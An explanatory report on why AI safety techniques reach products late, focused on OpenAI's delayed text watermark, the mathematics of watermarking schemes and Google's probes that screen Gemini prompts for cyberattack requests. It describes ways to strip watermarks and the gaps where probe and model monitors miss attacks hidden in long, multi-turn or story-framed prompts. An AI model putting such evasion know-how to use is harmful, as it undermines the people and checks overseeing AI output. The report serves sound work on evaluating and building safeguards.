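# Why validated AI safety techniques reach products late or not at all

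## What it means for a safety technique to be validated and to be deployed

Researchers at companies that build large AI models develop safety mechanisms, such as filters that stop a chatbot from helping with a cyberattack or hidden marks that let a computer recognise machine-written text. Some of these mechanisms run in products that millions of people use, but others pass their tests and then go unused for years. In 2022 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began to develop a text watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that a detector can find but a reader cannot. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* reports that the watermark was 99.9% effective on sufficiently long passages, according to the company's own documents. The blog post *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an insider who told the Wall Street Journal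 in August 2024 that release was "just a matter of pressing a button". OpenAI first let customers switch on a text watermark in October 2026.

Uptake of safety techniques is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training so that it learns to resist, is nearly universal among leading models. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system stays within set limits, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, have seen little use in products. Low uptake alone does not show that anyone held a technique back, because the technique may never have worked. Identifying a delay therefore requires first defining what counts as working and what counts as release.

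### From idea to effect

A safety mechanism can go through seven stages on the way from idea to real-world effect: published idea, working prototype, internal test, test on live traffic, release as an option, release by default, and outside verification. Some mechanisms skip stages or go through them in a different order. Text watermarks are a convenient example because they have gone through most of the stages publicly.

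In 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, proposed watermarking text through the randomness in a model's word choices. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces both the watermark in its Claude models and Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID-Text, to that proposal. In August 2024, the programmer Willison (2024) pointed out that OpenAI had already had working prototypes (code that marks text and a detector that finds the mark) for a couple of years.

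In an internal test, the developers measure the prototype against their own standard. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes several such tests of SynthID-Text. In one, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality, including correctness and helpfulness. In another, the watermark slowed the model by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds per token (the unit of text a language model produces, about three quarters of an English word).

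A test on live traffic follows the study with raters, because raters are not customers. Google sent a random fraction of real requests to a watermarked version of its chatbot Gemini and an equal number to the ordinary version, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Google then turned on the watermark in Gemini.

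A safety technique can be released as an option or turned on by default. OpenAI's October 2026 terms for its text watermark combine the two, as Rijo (2026) describes in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, or API, can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI said it would turn the watermark on by default over the following weeks for eligible users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the European Union, but it declined to do so worldwide. Anthropic had announced in August 2026 that its future models would mark text everywhere by default, because it had no durable way of limiting the watermark to one region.

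Outside verification means that someone other than the developer can check or use the mechanism. A teacher, for example, cannot use a watermark without access to a detector. OpenAI gives approved researchers and expert organisations access to its detector case by case. Anthropic promised a detection service when it announced its watermark, but did not yet have one. Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* on 2 December 2026 that companies were still struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law and "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

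Other safeguards have hardly got further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the safety policies that AI companies publish, found only two firms, OpenAI and G42 of Abu Dhabi, that describe any external check on their safeguards against misuse, and both leave it to their own discretion. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) summarises, also found few that systematically examine whether their documented controls match what happens in practice.

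### Where the clock starts and stops

How long a technique takes to reach a product depends on which stages are counted. Medicine has the same problem. Health researchers often repeat that evidence takes 17 years to reach clinical practice, and *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) searched 23 papers for the basis of that figure. Three sources arrived at 17 years, but their agreement was close to a coincidence because they measured different things. One measured the time from original research to implementation, another traced papers on newborn care back through four generations of citations, and the third measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale.

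OpenAI's watermark shows the same effect on a smaller scale. In August 2024, insiders said that work on the tool had begun two years earlier and that it had been ready for about a year.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Development begins, 2022 | Option for API customers, October 2026 | About four years |
| Ready for release, about mid-2023 | Option for API customers, October 2026 | About three years |
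| Ready for release, about mid-2023 | On by default worldwide | No date announced at the October 2026 launch |
| Ready for release, about mid-2023 | Effective detector open to the public | Not reached by early December 2026 |

A critic of the company can cite the bottom row and a defender can cite the second, and both will have the dates right. This report therefore needs fixed definitions.

A validated technique is a safety mechanism that has met its stated test in research or in internal trials. A mechanism can pass one test and fail another. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) lists five technical criteria for tools that detect AI content: accuracy, resistance to evasion, resistance to forgery, no loss of quality in the content, and the ability to handle work produced jointly by a person and a model. For a watermark, accuracy on untouched text is the easiest of these to demonstrate.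 *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this accuracy is only an upper bound on how well detection works in practice, because people edit, shorten and translate what they copy. A watermark can therefore score 99.9% in internal documents without contradicting OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026), which calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

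A deployed technique runs in a product that people outside the company use. It may run by default, as an option, or only in some regions, and the difference matters enough to mention whenever a technique is described as deployed.

Deployment delay is the time from a technique's first successful test to its first use in a product. It starts when the developers know, by their own measure, that the technique works. The end point is lenient to companies, since even an option that hardly anyone switches on counts as use. For OpenAI's watermark, the delay is between three and four years, depending on when the prototype first passed its tests.

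Any figure of this kind misses techniques that worked but never left the laboratory, because companies seldom announce a success they have not shipped. The dates for OpenAI's watermark are public only because a newspaper obtained them from insiders and internal documents. A delay can also be worthwhile. Morris and colleagues accept that some lag is necessary to make sure a treatment is safe and effective. As an example of adopting a treatment too early, they cite the drug lidocaine, which doctors widely gave preventively in heart attacks for 25 years with no evidence that it helped.

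### Watermarks, metadata, classifiers and probes

The mechanisms at issue differ in who gains from them and who pays.

When a language model could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally settles the choice. A text watermark uses a secret key and the last few words to settle it instead, so anyone who holds the key can later test whether a passage fits the resulting pattern. The benefit goes mostly to third parties such as teachers and readers, while the company pays for the system and its users lose the freedom to pass off the text as their own. The Decoder (2024) reported that in OpenAI's own surveys, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, yet nearly a third of ChatGPT users said that one would put them off. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes the same split in general terms, between an audience that wants to know what it is looking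 at and AI providers that have little motive to produce evidence pointing to their own tools.

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. The main standard is C2PA, also called Content Credentials. OpenAI has added it to pictures from its image generator DALL-E 3 since 2024, and camera makers and photo-editing software use it too. It places little burden on the company or its users, because the picture itself does not change and any compatible program can read the record. Viewers and news organisations benefit if the websites that pass the file along leave the record in place.

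A classifier is a model that screens prompts or answers for harmful content, such as instructions for a weapon. It protects possible victims, who may never have used the product, and protects the company from some of the blame. It also requires more computing from the company and leads to more refusals for users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a system for Claude and reported 23.7% more computing and a rise of 0.38% in refusals across 5,000 real conversations. Averages like these don't show the effect on people who ask about sensitive subjects for good reasons. Anthropic's model Fable 5 used to hand many biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these handovers by about 85%, mainly benefiting people with ordinary questions about health and education. With another classifier, however, Anthropic accepted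 more false alarms during routine coding, as it acknowledged when it redeployed the model.

A probe does the same job at a fraction of the cost. It is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes when it processes a prompt, so the only extra expense is the probe itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a full language model used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and a language model decided only the doubtful ones, under a tenth of the total, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. Probes have the same benefits as other classifiers and save the company most of the computing cost, but users still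 have to deal with false alarms.

The probes also show that a technique can pass its tests and still not be ready for a product. Earlier designs that did well on short prompts failed on very long ones, which real users send all the time. Kramár and colleagues had to change the design, and what they learned informed the probes that now run in Gemini. Anthropic also uses a probe, as the first stage of the production system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Interpretability may have seen little use in products overall, but probes are one branch of it that has reached them.

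### False positive rate and detection rate

Watermark detectors, classifiers and probes all decide whether to flag a case, and each can flag an innocent case or miss a true one. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a detector flags. The detection rate is the share of true cases that it flags.

Phan and colleagues give the example of a platform that scans one million documents, of which 1,000 carry a watermark. A detector with a 90% detection rate finds 900 of them. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags 999 of the 999,000 documents without a watermark. More than half of the 1,899 alarms are then false, and that share grows as watermarked documents become rarer.

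Lowering the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm increases both its detection rate and its false positive rate, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. The usual practice for watermarks is to fix the false positive rate at 1% and report the detection rate. OpenAI did this for textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026. Rijo reported that, on psychology texts, the detector found about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. Infosecurity Magazine relayed the older figure of 99.9% without a false positive rate.

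The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on their consequences. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% rate is good enough for education, where a false alarm can mean an accusation of cheating. For a classifier or a probe, a false alarm typically means a paying customer with a harmless request gets a refusal or a worse answer. When Kramár and colleagues tuned their probes, they gave false alarms on ordinary requests more weight than any other kind of error.

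### Three explanations for delay

There are three possible explanations for why a company would hold back a safety mechanism that has passed its test. The first is that the mechanism met its developers' standard but still wasn't good enough for the conditions of a real product. The second is commercial. If customers dislike a safeguard and rivals omit it, a company that adopts it alone puts itself at a disadvantage. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) describes this disincentive for watermarks. The third is that staff put launch conditions first, meaning the safeguards that company policy or the law requires before a product may go on sale, and leave everything else until later.

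## Text watermarking at OpenAI: the method, and the four years before release

Each of the three explanations assumes something about how good OpenAI's watermark was. That can be judged partly from the mathematics of the method, which Scott Aaronson worked out in 2022 and Google and Anthropic later adapted.

### How Aaronson's scheme marks a text

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The GPT models of 2022 had about 100,000 possible tokens. Software on OpenAI's servers then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson, whom Filan (2023) introduced as a professor spending a year at OpenAI, watermarked text by changing how the software picks the token, without changing the model. He described the idea publicly in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*.

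For each candidate token, a cryptographic function takes the secret key, the last few tokens of the text and the candidate itself, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. The values of r look random without the key, but anyone who has it can recompute them later.

Suppose the model is finishing a sentence about the weather and has two candidates.

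| Candidate | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| grey | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.572 |

"Grey" wins here, although the model gave "overcast" a higher probability. The function would return other numbers if the preceding words were different, and over many such contexts "overcast" would win 60% of the time, the same rate as in an ordinary random draw.

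The exponent 1/p produces this result. Since r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that r^(1/p) is below some value x is x^p. For "overcast" that chance is x^0.6. If "grey" scores x, it wins when "overcast" scores less, which happens with probability x^0.6. The probability density of "grey" scoring x is 0.4 times x^(-0.6). Multiplying the two cancels the powers of x and leaves 0.4 for every x between 0 and 1, so the total chance that "grey" wins is 0.4. The same calculation works with thousands of candidates, because the rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p and the powers cancel again.

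### How the detector finds the mark

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the user's prompt. This puzzled a reader of Aaronson's blog, who pointed out that without the prompt, the model would assign the passage different probabilities than it did originally. Aaronson replied in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that this was the main technical problem his scheme had solved. The key favours certain short runs of tokens regardless of the prompt, so the detector doesn't need the original probabilities.

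For each token, the detector recomputes r from the key and the few tokens before it, then adds ln(1/(1−r)) to a running total. A token with r = 0.5 adds 0.69 and one with r = 0.8 adds 1.61, so choosing "grey" in the example added more than twice as much evidence as "overcast" would have.

If a person wrote the text, the key had no influence on the words, so r is uniformly random and the average term is 1. *Permute-and-Flip* (2024), a paper on a related way of choosing tokens, gives the expected total for unmarked text as the number of tokens scored. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have a high r. When two tokens were equally likely, the one with the larger r was chosen, and the average term rises to 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. With four equally likely tokens, it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08. The average is only about 1.07 for a chosen token with p = 0.9, and 1 for a token that was certain,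 the same as for human writing.

The total for unmarked text also varies by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of tokens. The next table compares unmarked text with two extreme kinds of marked text. In the flexible kind, every token is an even choice between two candidates. In the factual kind, only one token in ten is such a choice, and the other nine are certain.

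| Tokens | Unmarked, average total | Standard deviation | Marked and flexible | Marked and factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 5 | 37.5 | 26.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 150 | 105 |
| 400 | 400 | 20 | 600 | 420 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 15,000 | 10,500 |

At 100 tokens, the flexible text scores five standard deviations above human writing, a gap that would almost never occur by chance. At 25 tokens the gap is only two and a half, so a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms would miss many watermarked texts. The factual text reaches five standard deviations only at 10,000 tokens, the length of a long chapter. A better detector can't fully make up for this, because the key leaves no trace where only one token was possible.

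Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Aaronson proved an upper limit, which depends on the average entropy, on how many tokens a detector needs for a given level of confidence. Most real prose lies between the two extremes in the table. With OpenAI's first working version, a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal.

Anthropic expects its watermark to be weaker in code than in other text, because code often has to be exact. Aaronson thinks most code has plenty of entropy, since programmers can choose their variable names and spacing and can write c=a+b or c=b+a. Both views could be right if code carries less signal per token than an essay but is usually longer.

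Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce their entropy further. A watermark that worked well on the GPT models of 2022 could therefore have needed longer passages to be detected in text from their successors.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token with a knockout tournament instead of Aaronson's formula. In a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats, and pairs them at random. A function that depends on the key and the last four tokens gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher number in each pair advances, with ties settled at random. The second and third rounds each use a different function, and the winner of the final becomes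 the next token.

Winning tokens tend to have more ones than random tokens. The detector recomputes the zeros and ones for every token in a text and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Each extra round adds evidence but uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds add less. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. In their tests, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's method, but both methods work less well on short and predictable passages.

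With two competitors per match, the tournament preserves the model's probabilities. If the model again gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, two randomly drawn candidates are both "overcast" with probability 0.36, and "overcast" wins regardless of the key. The candidates differ with probability 0.48, and each word then wins half the time in the long run, because the key isn't biased towards either. The total chance of "overcast" winning is therefore 0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.6, the same as the model's original probability.

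With three competitors per match, the same arithmetic gives "overcast" a probability of 0.588, so the watermark shifts the odds slightly towards the less likely word. Dathathri and colleagues call such settings distortionary. These settings make the watermark easier to detect but reduce text quality somewhat, so Google chose two competitors for Gemini.

In another well-known family of watermarks, the key sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists at each step, and the software raises the probability of the green words. The detector then counts the green words in a text. This boost can make a green word more likely than a red one that fits slightly better, which doesn't happen on average with Aaronson's method or with two-competitor tournaments.

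The guarantee holds on average over all the values the key could produce, but a company uses particular keys. Under Aaronson's original scheme, the same prompt with the same key tends to give the same answer, so a user who asks for five different opening lines could notice the repetition. Dathathri and colleagues describe guarantees of several strengths. The weakest covers a single token, and stronger ones cover a whole answer or several answers together. They chose the one that covers a whole answer and accepted that separate answers to the same prompt would vary somewhat less. Aaronson credits the cryptographers Christ, Gunn and Zamir with a later improvement that makes marked text indistinguishable from unmarked text for anyone without the key.

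### Whether a watermark makes prose worse

The largest test of this question is Google's live comparison of about 20 million Gemini responses, which found no significant difference in user ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Google used the setting that preserves probabilities and measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, each as a share of all user clicks. The watermarked version did very slightly better on both.

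The test is a little weaker than its size suggests. Only responses that users rated count towards the result, and there were fewer than 20 million of those. Each rating was either up or down, so the two differences are nearly the same measurement reported twice. The study in which human raters saw marked and unmarked answers side by side is a useful second check because the raters judged quality directly.

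John Gruber, a technology writer widely read by Apple users, rejected this evidence in August 2026, after Anthropic announced that it would mark Claude's text. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, he argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a careful writer always wants the best one. A watermark must sometimes make a worse word more likely, he reasoned, so it makes the text worse "by definition". He thought the thumbs data worthless because he wouldn't click thumbs-down if a chatbot listed mango and bananas as its favourite fruits where pineapple would have been the better word.

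Aaronson answered in the comments on his blog that Gruber had misunderstood how language models produce text. The software picks one point from "a cloud of probabilities," he wrote, so there is no original document for the watermark to spoil. The software engineer Sean Goedecke made the same argument with numbers. If Claude assigns a probability of 80% to "overcast" and 20% to "grey," the reader gets "grey" 20% of the time with or without the watermark.

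Aaronson is right on the central point. Gruber's argument holds for the green and red lists he described, but Anthropic had adapted SynthID-Text, whose probability-preserving form doesn't make worse words more likely. Google contributed to the confusion by writing, in a public description that Gruber quoted, that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores", although the scheme in Gemini keeps them the same on average. Gruber later conceded that a watermark might change only the source of the randomness without affecting quality, but he thought this highly unlikely and wanted to see examples.

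His criticism of the thumbs data is stronger. Clicks are a crude measure of prose and could miss a small loss of precision. But the main reason to think quality is unchanged is the calculation, which shows that each word keeps its probability. The live test checks that nothing went wrong when Google put the calculation into a large product.

A customer could still object in two cases. When software is set to always take the most likely token, there is no randomness for a watermark to use, so marking the text would mean changing it. The watermark could also reduce variety between answers, which comparing single answers would not reveal.

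Gruber also objected on principle. He found it offensive that anything other than his own needs should affect text written for him, an objection that measuring text quality cannot resolve. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that every AI product already results from thousands or millions of decisions, many unrelated to what the customer wants, and that people get angry only about the ones they notice.

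### From prototype to finished tool, 2022 to 2023

Aaronson worked out his scheme in the autumn of 2022, and Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, implemented and tested it. OpenAI had a working prototype by the November lecture. Aaronson told his audience that the watermark would survive if someone inserted or deleted a few words or rearranged some sentences, but not if another AI paraphrased the whole text. He hoped that OpenAI would include it in future GPT releases. He thought watermarking might become an industry standard that every responsible company used if developers could show that it was cheap and didn't harm quality.

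A student in the audience asked the speaker if he could delay the tool until May 2026, after graduation. OpenAI released it in October 2026.

Aaronson gave many talks about the method, including one at Anthropic, but never published a paper on it. By the time he tried to write one, other researchers already knew the scheme and had moved on. Rivals learned of the idea anyway, and Google was the first to put a text watermark into a major chatbot.

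In the meantime, OpenAI released a different detection tool to the public. This was a classifier, launched in January 2023, that guessed from a text's style whether an AI had written it. The Australian magazine Information Age reports that the company shelved it the same year. The classifier required no change to ChatGPT's answers and could examine text from any model, but it was too inaccurate to be much use. OpenAI was therefore willing to offer the public a detector, at least one that did not mark its customers' text.

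OpenAI conducted two surveys in April 2023, with conflicting results. One found the four-to-one majority worldwide in favour of a detection tool. The other was of ChatGPT users. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Willison (2024), *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, 69% of them expected cheating-detection technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a competitor did not.

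The surveys are compatible because the public was considering a tool that other people might have to put up with, while ChatGPT users were considering one that might expose their own work. The nearly 30% of users who said they would use ChatGPT less were responding to a scenario in which OpenAI added a watermark and a rival didn't. Their answers are weak evidence of what they would do if every chatbot had one. They were also predicting their own behavior, and people often keep using products they have said they would use less.

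Users feared false accusations, but that risk depends on the kind of detector. A classifier based on style can mistake a person's plain or formulaic writing for a machine's. Dathathri and colleagues note that such tools may have higher false positive rates for some groups, including non-native speakers. A watermark detector checks whether text agrees with a secret key, which a person writing unaided can match only by chance. The company can set the threshold to make chance matches as rare as it likes, but a stricter threshold misses more watermarked text. In April 2023, users who had encountered a detector had mostly encountered the style-based kind.

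### The internal debate and the statement of August 2024

The tool was ready by about mid-2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's tests had found no loss of quality in watermarked answers, as expected mathematically for a scheme that preserves the model's probabilities. Managers still disagreed about releasing the tool. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* described this as a split between acting responsibly and protecting the company's income.

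In May 2024, Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, announced at the company's annual developer conference that SynthID could now watermark text as well as video. The Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's very similar, unreleased tool that August.

OpenAI responded to the report on 4 August 2024 by updating a blog post from May. *Watermarking AI output, again* reproduces the update's main points. OpenAI confirmed that it had a text watermark, called it "highly accurate", and said it was still considering the method while researching alternatives. It gave two reasons for caution.

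The first problem was that people could remove the watermark. It held up against local changes, including some paraphrasing, but not against changes to the whole text. OpenAI listed three of these: translating the text, having another AI model reword it, and asking the model to insert a special character between every two words and then deleting those characters.

All three work because r depends on the neighbouring tokens. If the key uses the last four tokens, as in SynthID-Text, replacing one word spoils at most five terms of the detector's total, the word's own and the four that follow. In a text of several hundred tokens, the rest of the signal survives. Translation replaces every token. The trick with special characters leaves every word in place but changes what comes before it. The key includes the special characters while the model writes, so once the user deletes them, the detector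 computes r from different preceding tokens and gets numbers that played no part in the model's choice of words.

OpenAI's second reason was that a watermark could affect some groups more than others, and especially that it might stigmatise the use of AI as a writing aid by people who are not native speakers of English. Style-based classifiers can harm people through false alarms. Here the detector would be correct that the words came from ChatGPT, and the harm would come from what a teacher or employer concluded from that. A reader of the same blog post described a professor, fluent in English but not a native speaker, who used to spend a long time on routine emails and now edits drafts from ChatGPT. A detector would flag his emails in the same way as an essay that ChatGPT wrote for a student.

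Neither reason had to do with customers. In August 2026, however, Aaronson recalled that the company's leaders had decided against the watermark mostly because they feared customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor that didn't mark its text. His account fits the second survey's question about a rival, which would have been an odd question if the main concern had been cheats removing the watermark.

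The public reasons may still have been sincere, since the mark was easy to remove. But Aaronson had told an audience so in November 2022, before the surveys and before the tool was ready, so the weakness was not a late discovery that stopped a settled release. A company that expects to lose customers also has less reason to release an imperfect tool, so the two motives could easily have strengthened each other. The public record doesn't show which mattered more to each person in the debate.

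Aaronson had hoped California would settle the matter by requiring watermarks from every company. The state adopted a requirement for audio and visual content but exempted text.

### Images and audio first, then text

While its text watermark remained unreleased, OpenAI marked other kinds of content, as its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes. It began by adding signed metadata to images in 2024. Screenshots and uploads can remove metadata, so in May 2026 OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to its images as well. It also previewed a public web page where anyone could check whether an image came from its tools. In July it extended the watermark and the page to audio.

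This sequence shows that OpenAI's attitude to watermarks in general differed from its attitude to marking text. The company was willing to adopt a competitor's technology and give the public a detector for images, which users seldom pass off as their own work in class. The difference also has a technical reason, since software can alter a great many pixels in an image without visible effect, while a paragraph has only a few hundred words and anyone can rewrite it. OpenAI itself says text needed separate treatment because it is easy to rewrite, translate and edit.

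In August 2026, when the European Union's duty to mark AI text took effect, OpenAI said on a help page that it aimed to extend these signals, in line with its commitments under the EU's Code of Practice. Information Age noted that the plan included text but that OpenAI had not explained how or when it would carry it out. By then, Anthropic had announced a text watermark for all its future models. Aaronson wrote that month that, to his surprise, his idea from four years earlier seemed to be "actually happening", and he thanked the EU.

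### The terms of the October 2026 release

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced textGrain, a watermark for AI-written text. Sharma (2026) reported in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that the company presented it as a response to the EU AI Act. In the EU, the watermark is on by default for eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex on all free and paid plans, though OpenAI didn't explain what made text eligible. The company said that starting in one region gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". API customers worldwide could choose to use the watermark, but only with selected models at first. Customers who reach OpenAI's models through other companies' cloud services were to get it later, once OpenAI had arranged it with those companies.

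Only approved researchers and organisations can use the detector. Rijo reports that it shows only whether a text carries an OpenAI watermark. It doesn't identify the user or reveal the conversation. OpenAI kept it off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", while its checking page for images and audio stayed public. The company also said it planned to release the technology as open source and add details to its technical report.

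These terms answer some of the objections from 2023 and 2024 better than others. Restricting the detector makes teachers less likely to misread a result, which addresses the fears about accusations and stigma. Applying the watermark by default only in the EU keeps it away from most of the users who might leave because of it. The watermark is as easy to remove as before, since rewording or translating a text also erases most of textGrain's signal. OpenAI had cited this weakness as a reason for caution in 2024, but released textGrain with the same weakness in 2026.

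### What is new in textGrain

In Aaronson's scheme, the key fully determines each word choice. This gives the strongest signal, but it also means the same prompt can keep producing the same answer. In textGrain, OpenAI limits how much the key can influence each word and leaves the rest to chance. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) described the method within weeks of textGrain's release.

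The software first sorts the vocabulary into blocks. It then builds several columns, each an alternative set of probabilities for the blocks, and uses one column to choose the next token. For example, if there are two blocks of one word each, "overcast" with a probability of 0.6 and "grey" with 0.4, the first column might give "overcast" a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.4. The software uses each column half the time, so "overcast" still comes up with a probability of 0.6. The key determines which column favours which word, and the detector checks for this bias. If a block contains several words, the software picks among them according to their usual probabilities.

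An "entropy budget" limits the lean by setting the share of the model's uncertainty that the watermark may use. In the example, the two columns use about 13% and leave the rest to chance. Aaronson's scheme uses all of it. Much like his detector, this one adds up a score for each token, which is higher when the token agrees with the key.

A smaller lean leaves less evidence, and Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out how much this weakens detection. They considered very long texts in which the model had little freedom in choosing words and people later edited away most of the marked ones. In a text of n tokens, the share that keep their mark is proportional to n^(−a) and the model's uncertainty is proportional to n^(−b), so a larger a means heavier editing and a larger b means more predictable text. Aaronson's watermark remains detectable as long as 2a + b is less than 1, whereas textGrain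 with a fixed number of columns requires 2a + 2b to be less than 1.

If b is 0, as in free-flowing prose, the two conditions are the same and textGrain is at no disadvantage by this measure. The gap grows as the text becomes more predictable. At b = 0.4, Aaronson's scheme tolerates editing up to a = 0.3 and textGrain only up to a = 0.1. Compared with Aaronson's scheme, textGrain therefore loses the most tolerance for editing on the kinds of text that were hardest to mark in 2022, such as factual answers and mathematics.

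OpenAI reported more favourable results from its own tests, in which textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it had tried. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) says these included Google's SynthID. OpenAI gave no figures for the comparison at launch. Its results are compatible with the theoretical result, which concerns the limit of very long, heavily edited texts and compares textGrain with Aaronson's scheme rather than with SynthID.

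A watermark can leave some randomness in the text and still avoid this loss. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built a toy watermark that leaves as much randomness as textGrain but remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not. They trace the weakness to textGrain's small, fixed number of columns. More columns would make heavily edited text easier to detect, but only if OpenAI also replaced its detector, which adds up the terms and would therefore miss the extra evidence.

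## The view that the techniques were not ready for products

A mechanism can pass every test its developers set and still fail in a product, because customers send inputs that nobody thought to test. A filter that misses attacks leaves people less protected than they think, and a detector that raises false alarms can get a student accused of cheating. On this view, the years between a successful test and a release are mostly spent on engineering, and a company that moved faster would have released something worse. Some of the best evidence comes from Google DeepMind, whose researchers described in January 2026 what they had to fix before probes could monitor Gemini.

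### Why probes failed on long prompts

When Gemini reads a prompt, each layer of the network represents every token as a list of numbers. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested uses the lists from a layer near the middle. It scores each token by multiplying each number in its list by a weight and adding the results. It then averages the scores over the prompt and flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold. The researchers trained the weights on examples of cyberattack requests and harmless requests.

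This probe missed about 14% of the attacks in short prompts. When the researchers hid attacks in computer code, in prompts hundreds of thousands of tokens long, the probe missed 99% of them.

Averaging the token scores hides harmful requests in long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and every harmless token scores 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 5, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is about 0.001. A more elaborate design, the attention probe, learns to give suspicious tokens more weight. It still missed 88% of the long attacks, because even a tiny weight on each harmless token adds up over a long prompt.

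Training the probe on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the software had to keep moving data in and out. Such costs also limit experimentation. The researchers ran an automated search through about 2,500 probe designs, which would have been far more expensive with long training examples.

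They looked instead for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The main change was to take the highest score rather than an average. In the example above, the highest score is 10 however much code surrounds the request. But the longer the prompt, the more likely it is that some harmless token will score high by accident. One version caught every long attack in the test but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. For further experiments, the researchers selected a design that averages the scores within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so one odd token matters less.

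| Probe | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest single-token scores, 20 sets of weights | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The selected probe performed almost as well as the more resource-intensive one, without any long training examples. Releasing the original probe based on its short-prompt results would have left long prompts almost unguarded.

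### Sending the doubtful cases to a language model

A language model used as a monitor handles unfamiliar inputs better than a probe does. To avoid the cost of running one on every prompt, Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if its score is above the upper one. It sends only the doubtful cases in between to a language model.

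On the researchers' combined measure of error, the selected probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model used as a monitor, scored 2.04%. A combination of the two that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either alone. A cascade of this kind could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

The combined measure makes the probes look safer than they are. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense for a product in which attacks are rare, but a probe can miss many attacks and still get a good score. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation. When another model disguised the attack as part of a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

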